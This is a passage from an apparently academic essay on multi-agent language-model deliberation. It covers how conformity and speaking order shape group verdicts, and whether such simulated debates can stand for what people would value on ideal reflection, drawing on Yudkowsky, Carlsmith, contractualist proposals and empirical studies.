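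A new seed also changed the agents' starting opinions, their order, which of them had instructions to favour their own beliefs, and which were linked in the two partial networks. The three seeds therefore produced three different groups rather than repeat runs of the same deliberation.

Keeping opinions varied can make the verdict less repeatable. If a strategy leaves 13 agents on one side and 12 on the other, the majority reverses when one of the 13 switches sides.

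### What it costs to block influence

A protocol that reduces conformity also makes it harder for agents to persuade each other with good reasons. Suppose only C knows that Nora's parents had threatened to throw her brother out. If the agents vote independently, A and B never learn this and can outvote C.

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, modelled when a discussion can overturn a wrong majority. An agent whose private answer differs from the majority it sees will state the majority's answer anyway with probability c, and when it does, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. An agent that states its own answer may reconsider when it sees dissent, and γ is the net rate at which reconsidering leads to the right answer. While only a few agents are right, their number is multiplied in each round by

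Λ = 1 − c·a + (1 − c)·γ

The minority grows if Λ exceeds 1, which requires c to be below γ / (γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the threshold is about 55%. If agents withhold their dissent 30% of the time (c = 0.3), the minority grows by 27% a round and reaches 2.6 times its original size after four rounds. A protocol that halved both a and γ would leave the threshold unchanged, but the minority would grow only 1.7-fold over the same four rounds. Weakening bad and good influence equally could therefore leave the right answer outvoted when a four-round debate ends.

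To test the model, the researchers gave nine language models tasks in which agents had to pool private clues. As predicted, groups gained less from discussion as withholding rose relative to the threshold. Instructions to answer honestly reduced withholding and increased the gain, while instructions to value cohesion increased withholding and reduced the gain. Forcing agents always to repeat the majority's answer almost eliminated the gain. Preventing agents from ever repeating it helped only one of four models, GPT-4o mini, because the others already gave much the same answers in public as in private.

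Switching off step-by-step reasoning also increased the gain, although reasoning reduced conformity in several other experiments. Mansuri and colleagues found that reasoning made agents more likely to adopt the majority's answer in private too. Their measure doesn't distinguish conforming from finding the majority's clues convincing. The agents exchanged only a recommendation and at most one clue per turn, so the effect of full arguments remains untested.

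These results favour protocols that expose agents to dissent over protocols that isolate them from each other. In *Not Just RLHF* (2026), a single agent arguing for the right answer protected others from a wrong consensus across several kinds of pressure, while defensive instructions did not. When Kaesberg and colleagues had agents share their reasons but hide their verdicts, which might be expected to reduce conformity, accuracy on StrategyQA fell by 6.4 points and the agents' answers became more alike.

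Copies of one model with the same information lose less by working alone. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that copies did better when they corrected themselves alone than when they debated without guidance.

Nobody can measure γ on a moral question, because measuring it requires knowing the right answer. A designer can still test how often a relevant fact, such as the threat from Nora's parents, changes the group's verdict. If a protocol reduces the effect of who speaks first and the effect of that fact equally, it has only made the agents less likely to change their answers.

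## Whether an order-dependent verdict can show what people would value on reflection

Some writers want AI to act on what people would want after ideal reflection, rather than what they want now. People get facts wrong and have feelings they would rather not act on, and discussion is one way they correct themselves. Bringing all of humanity together for an ideal discussion is impossible, so simulating one with language models is appealing. Order effects are a particular problem for this use because the verdict is supposed to show what people would value, and a verdict that changes with speaking order partly reflects how the simulation was set up.

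### Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

In the best-known proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A without knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". The last condition makes interaction between people part of the process. He meant the result as a starting point, from which humanity could choose a different arrangement.

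Yudkowsky expected some of these extrapolations to diverge, and called this "spread". For example, someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events that nobody can predict. He wanted the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide where humanity's future choices show a lot of spread. He also wanted it to require more agreement to steer people into a particular future than to keep them out of one. Later in the essay, he moved his rules about agreement and influence out of the starting procedure, because they could make its mistakes too hard to correct. If the extrapolation was too chaotic, the attempt had to fail visibly and safely. He accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent, and ruled out forcing an answer in that case.

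He worries less about the designers' own choices. Different starting definitions of volition might lead to different endpoints, each the best by its own standard, and he would accept any that made a good place to live. He jokes about rolling dice to pick the program's random seeds. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary of the proposal, describes an AI that would act only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably agree. By that standard, an AI should not act on a verdict that depends on who spoke first.

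### Carlsmith's doubts about ideal reflection

Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines a theory of value that could support such proposals. According to this theory, something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would value it. Ideal reflection would then make things valuable rather than just detect their value, so we couldn't judge ways of reflecting by checking their results against an independent answer.

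Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This version wants to fill the world with intricate machines, for reasons the present Carlsmith cannot understand, and thinks a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. It may have seen something precious, or its values may have gone wrong as it developed.

To settle this, the theory has to specify the right way to reflect. Full information isn't enough, because a person who knows everything still has to resolve conflicts between values. The person's present views about how to reflect may not be enough either, since they may conflict or be mistaken. Asking whether the idealised self would approve of the process is circular, and almost any process can pass that test, since even someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might approve of the brainwashing.

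Carlsmith also notes that two versions of a person might read the same books and have the same experiences in a different order, and end up with different values. One response he considers is to hope that all reasonable procedures converge. Another is to accept some indeterminacy, since nearly all of a person's idealised selves might still agree that a life spent eating bricks would be a mistake. He tentatively favours treating idealised selves as advisers and leaving people to choose which of them to follow.

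### The case for simulating deliberation

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, make a detailed case for simulation. They start from contractualism, which bases decisions on agreements that people with different values would reach under fair conditions. This prevents one group from imposing its values on the rest, but it is rarely possible to bring together everyone a decision affects. An AI could instead follow established rules in ordinary cases and simulate a negotiation when a case is unusual or the stakes are high. They suggest, for example, that AI debaters could represent the stakeholders and a human committee could accept or reject the result. Developers could then train models on the accepted results.

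Levine and colleagues suggest measuring an arrangement x by the product of everyone's gains:

∏ Δu_i(x)

Here Δu_i(x) is how much better off person i is under x than without an agreement, and the ideal arrangement has the largest product of these gains. The formula does not include speaking order, so if a different order changes the simulated agreement, at least one of the two results is not ideal, unless they tie for the largest product.

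In an experiment, models that were told to simulate a negotiation gave nearly perfect answers, even when benefiting everyone required breaking a rule. The researchers had decided the correct answers themselves, and a single model simulated each negotiation, so the experiment did not test discussion among agents.

Other proposals are closer to representing people than to idealising them. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) explores training agents to stand in for particular people in a search for consensus. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where agents deliberate for people, starting from their views. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), simulated citizens with census-based profiles supply target preferences for a model, but they only vote, so there is no speaking order.

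*Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that language models could support a computational version of reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog proposes leaving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. The order in which such an AI considers the arguments could affect its values, even though the proposal doesn't involve a simulated group.

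### The argument from irrelevant factors

The objection to relying on an order-dependent verdict runs as follows:

1. The order in which agents speak has no bearing on what people would value on reflection.
2. If changing only the speaking order changes the verdict, the verdict rests partly on that order.
3. A verdict has authority as a guide to people's reflective values only if it rests on things that bear on those values.
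4. An order-dependent verdict therefore lacks that authority.

The first premise is hard to dispute when the agents are interchangeable copies of a model. If the agents represent people, fairness might require letting the injured party speak first, but that would justify choosing that order without showing that the resulting verdict is right. The second premise holds even if no agent conforms, because the order in which a group settles linked questions can decide the result, as List showed.

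The third premise is too strong if "authority" means evidence. Suppose people would reach one of two verdicts on reflection, and both are equally likely beforehand. In 40% of runs, a debate reaches the right verdict whoever speaks first. In the rest, it adopts the first speaker's verdict, which is right half the time. The debate is then right 70% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), so its verdict is still some evidence of what people would conclude on reflection. An order effect weakens that evidence, but removes it entirely only if the first speaker decides every run.

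The premise is more plausible if the deliberation is supposed to make the verdict correct, as ideal reflection does in the theory Carlsmith examines. There would then be no independent answer for the debate to approximate. If the debate ended in "wrong" under one speaking order and "not wrong" under another, there would be equal reason to count either verdict as what people value.

### Several acceptable endpoints

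One reply is that reflection may have several good endpoints and reaching any of them is enough. Yudkowsky accepts this for the designers' choice of a starting definition. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that several equilibria may be equally coherent, so the aim should be reliability rather than a single predictable outcome.

This is reasonable if something other than the deliberation shows that the endpoints are acceptable. Coherence alone can't show that, because a brainwashed person's values may also be coherent. Levine and colleagues' human committee could provide an outside check, but if it saw the result of only one speaking order, it would not know that it might have accepted the opposite result too.

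Speaking order is not a good reason to choose one arrangement over another, even when the two are truly tied. Suppose one arrangement gives two people gains of 4 and 1, while another gives each of them 2. Both products are 4, so the formula ranks the arrangements equally, but the person who would get 1 instead of 2 has a reason to care which one the group picks. A lottery might settle the matter fairly, but its result would be one of two acceptable arrangements, and nobody could present it as the one people would choose on reflection.

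### The spread as the result

Yudkowsky's account also suggests a better option than reporting one verdict. A designer could run the deliberation in many speaking orders, publish all the outcomes, and act only where they agree.

A wide spread of verdicts would be a reason not to treat any single one as what people would want. A narrow spread is less informative, because it may come from the model. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, had groups of six agents with Korean personas discuss policy questions for three rounds. Some groups began unanimous for one option, some unanimous for the other, and some evenly split. On six of seven questions, the groups ended close together wherever they had started. But on five of the seven, public opinion in national surveys lay outside the range where the groups ended.

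The people surveyed had not deliberated, so this doesn't prove the endpoints wrong. But the groups ended on the side that most personas had favoured before any discussion, which suggests a shared default. The personas were also far too alike. On the original questionnaire, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. A simulation with so little variation probably understates how far people would diverge on reflection.

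The share of runs that reach each verdict also depends on which orders, protocols and models the designer includes. If 70% of runs end in "wrong", that is no reason to think 70% of people would reach that verdict on reflection, or that there is a 70% chance humanity would.

### Human deliberation is path-dependent too

Parallel groups of people can also reach different outcomes by chance, as the experiments with music and political opinions showed. If order dependence disqualifies simulated verdicts, it seems to disqualify the verdicts of juries and citizens' assemblies too.

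As evidence of ideal reflection, those human verdicts have the same weakness, but people have other reasons to accept them. The members of an assembly can answer for their decision, and those it affects can often challenge it or ask for another. A simulated assembly doesn't gain the same legitimacy by sharing that weakness.

A more persuasive version of the reply is that path dependence is part of having values at all. People's values depend on whom they happened to meet and what they happened to read, and an ideal process that removed all such influences might leave nothing that anyone would recognise as their own. But this argument only applies to influences from a person's own life, and which agent opened a simulated debate is not one of them.

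Simulated groups may also differ from human ones in how they reach agreement. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, giving each agent one participant's initial answer. In the two comparisons that best matched how people and agents took part, full consensus was 34 to 44 percentage points more common among the agents. The agents' consensus did not track accuracy. A designer who cites human path dependence would therefore have to show that the same influences affect the simulation to a similar degree.

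*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) goes further and argues that simulated democratic deliberation differs in kind from real deliberation, because language models neither start with nor develop the different perspectives that make deliberation valuable. The evidence for a difference in degree is strong, but a difference in kind is harder to establish from the failures of present models, since better models might preserve more variety.

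### Reasons instead of verdicts

Deliberation may be useful for the reasons it produces, whatever verdict it reaches. Jang and colleagues favour using it this way. During a debate, their agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides.

Path dependence can help here, because different openings may bring out different considerations. If a consideration has a 20% chance of coming up in any one run, it has an 89% chance of coming up in at least one of ten independent runs. In Nora's case, a reader could collect the arguments about the broken promise, the misused money and the brother's reasons for secrecy from all ten runs, regardless of how many runs ended in "wrong".

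This reply works, but it gives up the claim that the objection attacked. The reasons would help people reflect, but people would still have to reach the verdict themselves. The reply also leaves open whether the agents need to talk to one another. Jang and colleagues had the same agents write alone, seeing only their own earlier turns, and these solo contributions scored at least as well as the debates for justification, respect and concern for the common good. The study could not test whether the arguments represented the range of views people hold, because its benchmarks measured only opinions. *Justice After Identity* also warns that models may produce polished reconciliations where real disagreement remains. Readers would then miss the conflict they needed to think about.

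### A faithful simulation and a single answer

Two questions remain: whether a simulation is faithful to the people it represents, and whether ideal reflection has a single result. Evidence on one does not settle the other.

Jang and colleagues tested faithfulness against a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 agents from the records of real respondents. Among the real participants who took a side, support for resuming was 59.3% before the final three-day session and 59.2% after it. Agents running on six models ended their debates with support between 31% and 49%, so a majority opposed resuming on every model. When the agents wrote alone, the results were within nine points of the debate results.

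The test was demanding, because each agent had only five facts about its respondent and the simulated session had no experts or moderators. It also compared the simulation with what people concluded in one actual deliberation, which might differ from what they would conclude under ideal conditions. A simulation that did not match the poll could therefore still be right about the ideal result, which nobody can observe. But the failure removes one of the few available reasons to trust the simulation's results about ideal conditions.

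Even a perfect simulation would not guarantee a single answer. Yudkowsky allows that there may be none, and Carlsmith explains how having experiences in different orders could produce several. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help it discover. Philosophers have also asked when different people's reflective equilibria converge. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes studies that simulate this using formal logic and simple classifiers. These simulations can show which assumptions lead to convergence, but not whether those assumptions hold for people.

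The table shows what repeated runs in different speaking orders could look like in each case.

| | Ideal reflection has one result | Ideal reflection has several results |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful simulation** | Runs agree | Runs differ, unless the set-up always favours the same result |
| **Unfaithful simulation** | Runs may agree or differ | Runs may agree or differ |

If runs disagree, the simulation is unfaithful, ideal reflection has no single result, or both. This rules out only the top left case. Runs could agree in any of the four cases, so agreement doesn't rule out any of them.

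Agreement is also easy to produce. Jang and colleagues found that about half the agents changed sides when the prompt left out their starting positions. Far fewer did so when the prompt restated each agent's position in one line. A designer could therefore make a deliberation more stable by adding a sentence to the prompt, without making the agents represent people any more accurately.
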